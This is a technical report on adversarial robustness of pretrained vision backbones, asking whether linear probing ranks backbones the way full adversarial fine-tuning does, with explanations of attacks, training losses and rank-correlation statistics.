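# Does linear-probe adversarial robustness predict full fine-tuning robustness across pretrained vision backbones?

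## Linear probing, full fine-tuning and adversarial robustness

Transfer learning adapts a neural network already trained on a large collection of images to a new task, usually one with far fewer labelled examples. The pretrained network without its original classifier is called the backbone. It turns an image into a list of numbers, the features, and a new classifier, the head, turns those features into a probability for each class of the new task. Linear probing (LP) trains only the head, while full fine-tuning (FFT) trains every weight in both the head and the backbone. Either method can produce a classifier that does well on ordinary photographs but fails on photographs that an attacker has altered by an amount too small to see, and some backbones fail much more than others. It is an open question whether the backbones that are most robust to these attacks after linear probing are also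 the most robust after full fine-tuning. A positive answer would be useful because linear probing trains only a tiny fraction of the weights.

### The two ways of adapting a backbone

Write the backbone as a function g with weights θ₁ and the head as a function h with weights θ₂. In the notation of *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of 40 pretrained backbones, the whole classifier is

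$$f_\theta(x) = h_{\theta_2}(g_{\theta_1}(x)), \qquad \theta = \{\theta_1, \theta_2\}.$$

The head is a single linear layer followed by a softmax, which converts class scores into probabilities. LP keeps the pretrained weights θ₁ fixed and trains only the head's weights θ₂. FFT starts θ₁ at its pretrained values and trains θ₁ and θ₂ together. The benchmark gives them separate learning rates, so the pretrained weights can change more slowly than the new ones.

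Linear probing trains far fewer weights than FFT. For a backbone with 1,000 features and a task with 100 classes, the head has about 100,000 weights, whereas the backbones in the benchmark have between 5 and 90 million. A linear head can only draw flat boundaries through the pretrained feature space, and it cannot change how far the features move when someone changes the pixels. FFT can also change how far the features move, which can make the model more or less robust.

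### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines adversarial examples for an image x that a classifier assigns to its correct class. Another image z is an adversarial example for x if the classifier assigns z to a different class, z lies within a distance ε of x, and z is a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

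The distance can be measured with any of several norms, and the choice determines what kind of changes the attacker can make. An l∞ bound limits the largest change to any single value. At ε = 4/255, the attacker can change every colour value in the image, but none by more than 4 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. An l2 bound limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. An l1 bound limits the sum of the absolute changes, and Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, note that it leads to sparse attacks, which leave most of the image unchanged. They use a budget of ε = 12 for l1, compared with the usual 0.5 for l2 and 8/255 for l∞. On CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small images with 3,072 values each, an l1 budget of 12 spread evenly would change each value by about one step in 255. The same budget could instead move 12 values across the full range. Larger images have larger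 l1 and l2 budgets, because those norms add up changes over more values, but the l∞ budget does not grow. *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, which works at 224 × 224 pixels, uses 75 for l1, 2 for l2 and 4/255 for l∞.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after the attack. An image that it gets wrong without any attack counts as wrong, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, make this explicit by splitting the robust error in two:

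$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f).$$

The natural error R_nat is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error R_bdy is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for a permitted change to move them across it. Two backbones can therefore have the same robust accuracy even if one has a lower natural error and the other a lower boundary error. Zhang and colleagues illustrate an extreme trade-off between the two errors with a toy example, a line divided into segments of width ε whose labels alternate. The ideal classifier gets every clean point right but every attacked point wrong, while a classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, whether or not the points are attacked.

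### How an attack finds its example

To find an adversarial example, an attacker looks for the permitted image x′ with the highest loss, which for a classifier is normally the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that it gives to the correct class. No formula solves this problem for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of both attack and defence. For an l∞ bound, its update rule is

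$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{B(x,\epsilon)}\Big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(f(x_k), y)\big)\Big),$$

where y is the correct label, α the step size, B(x, ε) the set of permitted images and Π the projection back into that set. One run goes as follows.

1. Start from the clean image, or from a random point within the bound.
2. Run the current image through the network and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives for each pixel value the direction that makes the classifier worse.
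4. Move every value by α in that direction.
5. Clip whatever has strayed further than ε from the original, or outside the valid range.
6. Go back to step 2, until the K steps of the budget are spent.

With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a common setting, a pixel value that always moves in the same direction reaches its limit after four steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, takes a single step of size ε. Under an l2 bound, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. Under an l1 bound, the steepest step would change only the value with the largest gradient, which makes slow progress, so practical l1 attacks spread each step over many values.

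Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. Croce and Hein later traced PGD's failures in practice to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very near 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction in which to change the image. The network then looks robust, but dividing all its scores by a constant can make the attack work again without changing any of the network's decisions.

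Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which starts with a step size of 2ε, halves it when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far. One version maximises cross-entropy. The other uses a loss built from ratios of score differences, so rescaling the model's scores does not weaken the attack. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. AutoAttack counts the model as failing on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

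Weak attacks can misrank models because they overstate some models' robustness more than others'. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic defences and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. On CIFAR-10, one defence fell from a reported robust accuracy of 66.9 per cent to 26.9, while the network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.0 to 44.0. The first model's reported 20-point lead became a 17-point deficit. For this reason, the public leaderboard RobustBench lists robust accuracy under AutoAttack. It covered more than 120 defences when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) described it.

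Not every study that uses the AutoAttack software scores each image by the worst of the four attacks. The appendix of *A Guide to Robust Generalization* describes an iterator that moves to the next type of perturbation with each test image. This seems to mean that each image faces only one attack, which would make the paper's robust accuracies somewhat too high.

### Training against attacks

The main defence is to train on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues cast it as two nested problems, an attacker who maximises the loss inside a trainer who minimises it:

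$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} L(f_\theta(x'), y)\Big].$$

In practice the trainer runs K steps of PGD or APGD on every training image, obtains an attacked version x′_K, and updates the weights on that. With cross-entropy (CE) as the loss, this gives classic adversarial training, or Classic AT:

$$L_{\text{AT}}(x,y) = \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x'_K), y\big).$$

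The formula rewards only a high probability for the correct class on the attacked image, and the clean image does not appear in it.

TRADES, the loss that Zhang and colleagues derived from their split of the robust error, treats accuracy and stability separately. In the form that the 2025 benchmark uses, it is

$$L_{\text{TRADES}}(x,y) = \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x'_K)\big).$$

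The first term penalises wrong predictions on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, to penalise any change in the prediction between the clean and the attacked image. The second term doesn't use the label, so it doesn't penalise a prediction that is wrong but stays the same under attack. The weight β sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 1 to 5 for a small residual network on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 44.7 to 50.6 per cent and clean accuracy fell from 87.0 to 81.7 per cent.

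*A Guide to Robust Generalization* tests a version of TRADES that differs from the one Zhang and colleagues proposed. In the original, the attack used during training maximises the change in prediction. It starts from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because at the clean image both the change and its gradient are zero. The Guide instead uses the same attack for both losses, ten steps of APGD on cross-entropy under an l∞ bound of 4/255. This makes its comparison of the losses cleaner. It also fixes β at 1, well below the 6 with which Zhang and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 results.

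### Robust and ordinary pretraining

Adversarial training can also happen during pretraining. Robust pretraining uses adversarially perturbed images, while ordinary pretraining uses unperturbed images, with or without labels. Of the 40 backbones in the benchmark, five had robust pretraining and 35 had ordinary pretraining. All five were trained by Classic AT on ImageNet-1k, a common dataset of photographs in a thousand classes. The pretraining method and the adaptation method are separate choices, but phrases such as "a robust model" tend to blur them.

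### Four measurements that share two names

Linear probing and full fine-tuning can each train on clean images (standard adaptation) or adversarially perturbed ones (adversarial adaptation), so "linear probing robustness" and "fine-tuning robustness" can each mean two things. In all four cases, the evaluator attacks the trained classifier at test time.

| Measurement | Weights that change | Training images | Where robustness can come from |
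|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LP | Head | Clean | The pretrained backbone |
| Adversarial LP | Head | Attacked | The backbone, plus a head fitted to attacked features |
| Standard FFT | Backbone and head | Clean | Whatever pretrained robustness survives the updates |
| Adversarial FFT | Backbone and head | Attacked | Surviving robustness, plus what the backbone learns on the new task |

Adversarial LP trains only the head, but the attack still runs through the whole network, because the gradient has to reach the pixels.

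Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, took all four measurements from the same robustly pretrained backbones, a ViT and a Swin (both image transformers), and found that they can differ widely. After standard adaptation to Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, linear probing kept at least 20 per cent more robustness than any other method they tried, including full fine-tuning, at similar clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it had no clear advantage. When they adapted the Swin backbone to Caltech256 adversarially, the adaptation itself accounted for 99 per cent of the final robustness with full fine-tuning, but only 13 per cent with linear probing. A high adversarial LP score therefore mostly reflects the pretraining, while a high adversarial FFT score mostly reflects what the network learned afterwards. Backbones without robust pretraining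 gave the probe little robustness to build on, and adversarial LP stayed below 5 per cent robust accuracy on both datasets.

The claim that LP predicts FFT means different things depending on which LP and FFT measurements are compared, and evidence for one pair does not carry over to another. If standard LP predicts standard FFT, the backbones that start out most robust also lose the least robustness when fine-tuned without protection. If adversarial LP predicts adversarial FFT, the backbones whose existing features best support a robust linear classifier also learn robustness best when all their weights are trained. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* tests this second claim, with 50 epochs (passes over the training data) of each method, labelled LP-50 and FFT-50. Predicting adversarial FFT from standard LP would be the most convenient, since the probe would train only on clean images and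 attacks on it would be computed only at test time, but it is also the hardest prediction to make.

A gap in robustness between LP and FFT also doesn't show whether the two methods rank backbones differently. Hua and colleagues mostly compare methods on a given backbone, but choosing a backbone requires comparing many backbones under each method. If LP scored ten points below FFT on every backbone, the two rankings would still agree perfectly, which is why studies of this question rely on rank correlation.

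### Why anyone would want a proxy

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* calls the supply of open-source backbones "endless". They differ in architecture, size, pretraining data and pretraining method, and a practitioner with a new dataset has little guidance in choosing among them. Trying them all takes a lot of compute because robust fine-tuning attacks every training image. According to the benchmark, using ten attack steps per image takes about ten times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning. Its 40 backbones and two losses give 80 configurations to fine-tune on each dataset, before any search over learning rates. A probe that ranked those configurations roughly correctly would let the practitioner run full adversarial fine-tuning on only the top few.

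## How agreement between two robustness rankings is measured

Linear probing and full fine-tuning on the same backbones give two lists of scores, and a correlation coefficient measures their agreement on a scale from −1 to 1. Pearson's r measures how close the relation between the scores is to a straight line, which is a stricter test than choosing a backbone requires. Suppose four backbones have robust accuracies of 1, 2, 4 and 30 per cent after linear probing, and 40, 45, 50 and 55 per cent after full fine-tuning. The order is the same in both lists, but Pearson's r is only 0.83 because the last probe score is so far from the others. Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau depend only on the order, so both equal 1 here.

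### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Spearman's rho is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of scores. When there are no ties, it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where n is the number of backbones and d_i is the difference between the two ranks of backbone i. Because the formula squares the differences, one backbone that is four places out lowers rho as much as sixteen backbones that are each one place out.

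Kendall's tau compares backbones two at a time. A pair is concordant if both methods put the same backbone ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

A tau of 0.5 therefore means that the two methods agree on three quarters of the pairs. Tau usually comes out lower than rho on the same data, so a tau from one study can't be compared with a rho from another. Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, calculated rho, tau and a weighted tau for the same rankings and found that the coefficients differed by up to 0.227.

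Their paper belongs to a literature on transferability metrics, which are scores that take little compute and are meant to predict a pretrained model's accuracy after fine-tuning. That literature deals with accuracy on clean images, but it has examined how to compare a low-compute ranking with a high-compute one more closely than robustness research has. Researchers in this area often use weighted tau because practitioners mainly care about the order of the few best models, as Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) point out in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*. In the usual version, a pair of models ranked r and s after fine-tuning gets a weight of 1/r + 1/s, so misordering a pair that includes the top model lowers tau the most.

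Ties need a convention. For rho, the usual one gives tied backbones the average of the places they occupy (1, 2.5, 2.5, 4) and then applies Pearson's formula to the ranks, since the shortcut above no longer holds exactly. Claßen and colleagues instead give tied models the better place (1, 2, 2, 4). For tau, a tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant. If it still counts in the denominator, as in the formula that Agostinelli and colleagues give, two rankings with ties can never reach a tau of 1. A common variant, tau-b, corrects for this by replacing the denominator with

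$$\sqrt{(P - T_1)(P - T_2)},$$

where P is the number of pairs and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in each ranking. If one method gives every model the same score, neither coefficient has a value. This happened to Claßen and colleagues with one of their seven metrics on some datasets.

### A worked example with seven backbones

This example uses the seven smallest backbones in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, all with ordinary pretraining on ImageNet-1k. The scores below are for adversarial adaptation with TRADES. The sum score adds up a configuration's accuracy on six datasets under five test conditions (clean images, three kinds of adversarial attack, and common corruptions such as blur), so the maximum is 30.

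| Backbone | FFT-50 score | LP-50 score | FFT-50 rank | LP-50 rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoaT-tiny | 15.83 | 1.46 | 1 | 5 | −4 | 16 |
| EdgeNeXt-small | 14.66 | 4.61 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DeiT-tiny | 11.27 | 3.54 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| RegNetX-004 | 9.00 | 2.12 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| MobileNetV3 | 8.87 | 3.41 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| MobileViT-small | 5.63 | 0.28 | 6 | 7 | −1 | 1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 3.47 | 0.54 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

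The squared differences add up to 24, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 24}{7 \times 48} = 0.571.$$

Six of the 21 pairs are discordant: CoaT-tiny with each of the four backbones that rank above it in the linear probe, RegNetX-004 with MobileNetV3, and MobileViT-small with EfficientNet-B0. Tau is therefore (15 − 6)/21 = 0.429. Pearson's r on the raw scores is 0.61. Weighted tau is only 0.22, because four of the six discordant pairs involve CoaT-tiny, which ranks first after fine-tuning.

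Without CoaT-tiny, rho rises to 0.886 and tau to 0.733, but 0.886 isn't the better estimate, because the only reason to exclude CoaT-tiny is that it doesn't fit the pattern. It is also the backbone that a practitioner would most want the probe to identify.

### Few models

A confidence interval shows how little seven backbones can establish. The standard method uses the Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale of the correlation so that its sampling error is roughly normal:

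1. Transform rho: z = artanh(0.571) = 0.650.
2. Calculate the standard error of z. For Spearman's rho a common approximation is √(1.06/(n − 3)), which for n = 7 is 0.515.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.359 to 1.659.
4. Transform back with tanh.

The resulting 95 per cent interval runs from −0.34 to 0.93, or from moderate disagreement to nearly perfect agreement. The approximation is rough for so small a sample, but an exact count for tau also gives only weak evidence of agreement. Of the 5,040 possible orders of seven backbones, 602 have six or fewer discordant pairs, so two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 12 per cent of the time.

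With 40 backbones, the same rho of 0.57 would have an interval from 0.31 to 0.75. Counting each backbone twice, once per training loss, does not double the evidence, because both configurations start from the same pretrained weights.

Leaving out one backbone at a time also shows the problem. In the example, rho then ranges from 0.37, when either MobileViT-small or EfficientNet-B0 is removed, to 0.89. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, ran a similar check on a standard benchmark of 11 pretrained networks. For every transferability metric they tested, removing a single network sharply lowered the weighted tau on at least one dataset. Pools of this size are still normal. *Benchmarking Transferability* (2025), for example, uses a pool of 11 supervised models and a pool of 10 self-supervised models.

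Agostinelli and colleagues built 715,000 variations of an experiment that compares transferability metrics, to measure how much the results depend on the pool of models, the target dataset and the measure of agreement. They changed one of these at a time and used Kendall's tau to measure how well the ranking of the metrics held up. For image classification, the average tau was 0.80 when only the pool changed, 0.69 when only the measure changed and 0.62 when only the dataset changed. For semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image, the corresponding averages were 0.60, 0.53 and 0.23. A correlation from a single dataset is therefore weak evidence about another dataset, even with a large pool of models.

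### Noisy scores

The confidence interval does not account for measurement error in the scores. An accuracy near 50 per cent measured on 1,000 test images has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Five of the six datasets in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* have test sets of that size, and the sixth, Land Use, has 420 images, which raises the standard error to 2.4 points. The standard error of a sum score could be about 0.1 if a model's errors under the five test conditions are independent, and about 0.2 if the model gets the same images wrong under all of them.

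Some gaps in the example are no larger than that. RegNetX-004 beats MobileNetV3 by 0.13 after full fine-tuning, and swapping their ranks would raise rho to 0.61. DeiT-tiny beats MobileNetV3 by the same margin after linear probing, but swapping their ranks instead would lower rho to 0.50.

Training adds more noise because runs with different random seeds end with different weights. The benchmark reports no repeated runs, so its tables don't show how large this effect is. In *Which Model to Transfer?*, Renggli, Pinto and colleagues (2020) dealt with it by training five times for each model and task and taking the median. Claßen and colleagues show how unstable a fine-tuned ranking can be when data are scarce. They fine-tuned 12 networks on a breast ultrasound dataset, using either all 546 training images or one of two random 5 per cent samples. A network pretrained on blood-cell images came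 third, sixth or tenth depending on which of the three sets they used.

Independent noise in either list tends to pull a correlation towards zero. A low rho may therefore mean that the probe and fine-tuning rank the backbones differently, or only that the scores are too noisy to show that the rankings agree.

### Scores near zero

Two adjacent models are one rank apart whether their scores differ by 0.001 or 0.3, which becomes a problem when many models fail almost completely. A classifier that gives every image the same label is unaffected by attacks, so if the classes are equally common, its accuracy stays at about one divided by the number of classes. Its sum score on the benchmark's six datasets would be about 0.55. After linear probing with TRADES, EfficientNet-B0 scored 0.54 and MobileViT-small 0.28. Neither score is evidence of a useful classifier, and the order of the two means very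 little. Treating them as tied in the probe ranking changes rho from 0.57 to 0.59, and tau from 0.43 to a tau-b of 0.49.

The effect can be much larger with the benchmark's other score, the Borda score, which ranks the configurations separately for each dataset and test condition and gives each one points for those it beats. The EfficientNet-B0 probe with TRADES is 77th of 80 configurations by sum score but 10th by Borda score. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* does not explain the gap. One plausible reason is that the probe behaves much like a classifier that always gives the same answer. It would then keep about 1 per cent accuracy under attack while most others fall to zero, and so earn nearly full points.

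The same thing happens at the top of the scale. Claßen and colleagues report that every network they fine-tuned on the full blood-cell dataset scored at least 0.99 out of 1 on their second measure, the area under the ROC curve, so minor differences decided the ranking.

### Pooling unlike models

Mixing different groups of models can create a correlation that exists in none of them. Suppose four large backbones all beat four small ones under both methods, but within each group the probe ranking is the exact reverse of the fine-tuning ranking. Rho is then −1 within each group but 0.52 across all eight backbones. The positive correlation comes entirely from the difference in size, which the practitioner could have looked up without running the probe.

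Singh and colleagues found this problem in the standard benchmark for transferability metrics, where most of the 11 networks are different sizes of two designs, ResNet and DenseNet. They ranked the networks once, mainly by size, and used that ranking for every dataset without looking at the data. Its average weighted tau was 0.91, compared with 0.57 for the best transferability metric. When they removed the four largest ResNets and DenseNets, every metric fell below 0.6 on all but two datasets.

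Pooling can also hide agreement. If one group of four holds the top places after probing and the bottom places after fine-tuning, rho for all eight is −0.52 even if the two rankings agree perfectly within each group. Agostinelli and colleagues found a reversal of this kind when they ranked target datasets for a fixed model, instead of models for a fixed dataset. They made 100 small datasets from a larger one by sampling between 2 and 100 per cent of its classes. LogME, a transferability metric, had an average weighted tau of −0.78, while using the number of classes as the score gave 0.87. Once every small dataset had the same number of classes, LogME's average rose to 0.46.

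The remedy is to calculate the correlation within groups of similar models as well as across them. Each group contains fewer models, so the confidence intervals widen again. The seven-backbone example avoids mixing sizes, losses and pretraining methods, but its interval is too wide to support a conclusion.

### Top-k overlap and regret

A practitioner who will fine-tune only a few backbones needs to know whether the probe's top choices include the most robust ones. Top-k overlap is the share of the k most robust backbones after fine-tuning that are also among the k most robust under the linear probe. In the example it is 0 for k = 1, one half for k = 2 and two thirds for k = 3. Choosing k of the n backbones at random would give k/n on average, which is 0.43 for three out of seven, so the overlap at k = 3 is only about 0.24 above chance.

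Overlap doesn't show how much a miss costs. Regret does, and Renggli and colleagues define it for a practitioner who can afford to fine-tune B models. If t(m) is the accuracy of model m after fine-tuning, M the whole pool and S the B models that the proxy selects, then

$$\text{regret} = \max_{m \in M} t(m) - \max_{m \in S} t(m).$$

Their full definition uses the expected value of each term because training is random. They also define a relative regret, which divides the regret by the error rate of the best selected model. This gives the share of that model's errors that the right choice would have avoided. Agostinelli and colleagues instead divide the accuracy of the proxy's first choice by the best accuracy in the pool.

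In the seven-backbone example, the probe ranks EdgeNeXt-small first. Its fine-tuned score is 14.66, and the best fine-tuned score is 15.83, from CoaT-tiny. The regret is therefore 1.17, or an average of 3.9 percentage points of accuracy over the 30 tests. The relative regret is 7.6 per cent and the ratio is 0.93. Fine-tuning the probe's top two, three or four backbones would not reduce the regret, since CoaT-tiny is fifth in the probe ranking.

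A high rho doesn't guarantee low regret. In the following invented example, one of eight backbones is far more robust than the rest after full fine-tuning, and two proxies each give a predicted ranking.

| Backbone | Robust accuracy after FFT (%) | FFT rank | Rank by proxy X | Rank by proxy Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 45 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| C | 44 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| D | 43 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
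| E | 42 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| F | 41 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| G | 40 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| H | 39 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

Proxy X has a rho of 0.93, but choosing its top-ranked backbone, B, loses 15 percentage points of robust accuracy. Fine-tuning its top two would not reduce that loss, because it ranks A third. Its weighted tau, 0.70, is also little indication of the problem. Proxy Y ranks the best backbone first, so its regret is zero, but it reverses the order of the rest, which gives it a rho of −0.33.

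Regret can also be low in real model pools when correlation is weak. *LEAD* (2025), which proposes its own transferability metric, compares several existing ones on the Caltech image dataset. One of them, ETran, had a weighted tau of only 0.41, but the model it ranked first reached 99 per cent of the best accuracy in the pool.

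## Evidence that linear probing predicts full fine-tuning

The main evidence that linear probing and full fine-tuning rank backbones similarly comes from *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, which Maxime Heuillet and eight co-authors presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025. They adapted the same 40 backbones by adversarial linear probing and by adversarial full fine-tuning, and concluded that the probe is a good proxy for fine-tuning that takes less compute. Their published scores support this fairly well when the probe trains with TRADES, but much less well when it trains with Classic AT. It is also unclear how much of the agreement reflects robustness, because two fifths of the tests involve no attack.

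### Design of the benchmark

Half of the backbones in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* had a single stage of ordinary supervised pretraining, on ImageNet-1k or a larger version of it. Another six had two such stages, starting with the larger dataset. Nine learned at least partly without class labels: four from images alone, three from images paired with captions, and two from captioned images followed by class labels. The remaining five were robustly pretrained. The backbones include convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids of the two.

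Heuillet and his co-authors paired every backbone with both losses and trained each of the 80 configurations in three ways: LP-50, FFT-50 and FFT-5 (full fine-tuning for five epochs). They left out linear probing for five epochs because it would restrict both the number of trainable weights and the training time. Across six datasets, this produced 1,440 classifiers, and testing each under five conditions gave 7,200 accuracies.

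| Dataset | Training images | Classes | Agreement between test conditions after FFT-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 1,020 | 102 | 0.81 |
| UC Merced Land Use (satellite images) | 1,428 | 21 | 0.81 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 3,128 | 37 | 0.68 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 3,334 | 100 | 0.78 |
| Caltech101 (everyday objects) | 5,899 | 101 | 0.85 |
| Stanford Cars | 6,922 | 196 | 0.85 |

The last column gives the paper's mean absolute correlation. This is the absolute Spearman correlation between the 80 configurations' accuracies under two test conditions, averaged over all pairs of conditions. A value near 1 means the configurations rank in much the same order whether the test images are clean, corrupted or attacked.

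All the training uses the same l∞ attack, so the l1 and l2 attacks and the corruptions appear only at test time. The corruptions include noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, at the third of five severity levels. The training sets are deliberately small because practitioners in fields such as aerospace and medical imaging often have only a few thousand labelled images.

Each configuration got 140 minutes on one GPU for hyperparameter search. For LP, the search covered the head's learning rate, its weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and whether to lower the learning rate over time. FFT added a separate learning rate and weight decay for the backbone. The paper calls equal time fairer than an equal number of trials because practitioners also work within a compute budget. However, larger backbones complete fewer trials in 140 minutes, and FFT has five settings to search where LP has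 three. A low FFT-50 score could therefore come from a poor backbone or from a search that ended too early.

The search also minimised the training loss on samples of the validation set and did not use accuracy. Low loss and high accuracy usually go together, but one can occur without the other when a frozen backbone is not very robust to attack.

### The proxy claim and its coefficients

Heuillet and his co-authors compare LP-50 and FFT-5 as stand-ins for FFT-50. In the Guide, they call LP-50 "the most reliable low-cost proxy to FFT-50", especially with TRADES. They base this on the sum score, which adds up a configuration's 30 accuracies.

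The paper presents its correlations in a figure. The following table gives Spearman correlations with FFT-50, computed for this report from the paper's ranking tables. They agree with the paper's claim.

| Proxy | Score | All 80 configurations | TRADES (40) | Classic AT (40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP-50 | Sum | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| FFT-5 | Sum | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| LP-50 | Borda | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.32 |

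By sum score, LP-50 has a higher correlation than FFT-5 in every column, and the highest is 0.77, for the TRADES probe. Using the same approximation as in the seven-backbone example, the 95 per cent interval for that correlation is 0.60 to 0.87. For the Classic AT probe it is 0.15 to 0.67, so the agreement could be anything from negligible to fairly strong. The interval for FFT-5 with TRADES, 0.24 to 0.72, overlaps with the one for LP-50, so the probe's advantage is likely but not certain.

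The TRADES result does not depend on any single backbone, since rho stays between 0.75 and 0.82 when any one is left out. It is highest without CoaT-tiny, the small hybrid that also weakened the agreement in the seven-backbone example. CoaT-tiny ranks 12th of 40 after fine-tuning but 35th after linear probing, and contributes about a fifth of the sum of squared rank differences. Agreement is better near the top, where seven of the eight best backbones under TRADES linear probing are also among the eight best after fine-tuning. Some of the correlation across the whole pool may come from differences in size, as in any pool that mixes small and large networks.

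The correlation of 0.65 over all 80 configurations is a slightly different test because it covers the choice of backbone and loss together. TRADES has the higher average sum score under both methods (12.6 against 10.1 after FFT-50 and 4.4 against 3.4 after LP-50), so someone using the probe would pick the right loss on average, which contributes to the correlation.

Five epochs of full fine-tuning (FFT-5) predict the fifty-epoch result less well than fifty epochs of linear probing (LP-50) do. The likely reason is the large batch size. The benchmark updates the weights once per 1,042 images, which is more than the whole Flowers training set, so five epochs amount to about five updates on Flowers and about 35 on Stanford Cars, the largest dataset. In that time a new head has to learn up to 196 classes while the backbone adjusts to both the task and the attack. The FFT-5 ranking therefore probably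 depends heavily on which backbones learn quickly at the start. Because LP-50 makes ten times as many updates, the benchmark doesn't show that a probe predicts better than partial fine-tuning in general.

Even where linear probing and full fine-tuning rank backbones in the same order, their scores differ. The best FFT-50 configuration scores 19.79 and the best LP-50 configuration 9.13. The Guide describes the first score as 53 per cent higher, but it is 117 per cent higher; 53 per cent is roughly how far the second score falls below the first. The paper makes the same mistake with FFT-5, where the best score is 7.73 and "61% higher" should be 156 per cent. A probe score therefore does not estimate the robustness that a backbone will reach after fine-tuning, even if it helps to rank backbones.

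### Why the probe's loss matters more than the fine-tuning loss

Classic AT may show weaker agreement because its fine-tuned ranking is harder to predict or because its probe is a worse predictor. To separate these explanations, the following correlations by sum score include comparisons of probes trained with one loss and fine-tuned models trained with the other. These correlations were also computed here from the tables in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*.

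| Probe | FFT-50 with TRADES | FFT-50 with Classic AT |
|---|---|---|
| LP-50 with TRADES | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| LP-50 with Classic AT | 0.47 | 0.45 |

The TRADES probe predicts both fine-tuned rankings fairly well, while the Classic AT probe predicts neither well. On this evidence, a practitioner would do better to probe with TRADES even when planning to fine-tune with Classic AT. By Meng's test for correlations that share a variable, the two probes' correlations differ by about 3.2 standard errors for TRADES fine-tuning and 2.4 for Classic AT fine-tuning, which is more than chance would normally produce. However, the benchmark was not designed to test this difference, and another pool of backbones could give a smaller effect.

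The TRADES probe ranking correlates with the TRADES fine-tuning ranking at 0.77. The Classic AT and TRADES fine-tuning rankings also correlate with each other at 0.77, so the probe predicts the outcome of TRADES fine-tuning about as well as a complete fine-tuning run with Classic AT would.

The formulas of the two losses suggest why the probes differ. Classic AT trains the head only on attacked images. If the backbone is frozen and had ordinary pretraining, the attack can move the features so far that no linear head classifies them correctly. Confident predictions then produce a very high loss on the attacked images, so training favours giving every class nearly the same probability. For 100 classes, this keeps the loss near ln 100, or about 4.6, regardless of the attack, but does little to make the head separate the classes. TRADES also penalises predictions that change under attack, but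 its first term still favours correct predictions on clean images. A head trained with TRADES can therefore give the classes similar probabilities, which change little under attack, and still give the correct class a slightly higher one.

Individual backbones fit this explanation. ConvNeXt-tiny, a convolutional network pretrained with ImageNet-22k, scores 15.1 after fine-tuning with TRADES and 13.1 with Classic AT, but its probe scores are 6.8 with TRADES and only 1.9 with Classic AT. EdgeNeXt-small scores 14.7 and 12.9 after fine-tuning, and 4.6 and 1.2 with probes. In both cases, the Classic AT probe score understates how well the backbone performs after fine-tuning. DeiT-small, a robustly pretrained transformer, instead scores higher with Classic AT (9.1) than with TRADES (7.0), as one might expect if its features still carry useful information after an attack.

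If this explanation is right, the TRADES probe is a better proxy because it measures more of the backbone's accuracy on clean images. The probe's own robustness would contribute little to that advantage.

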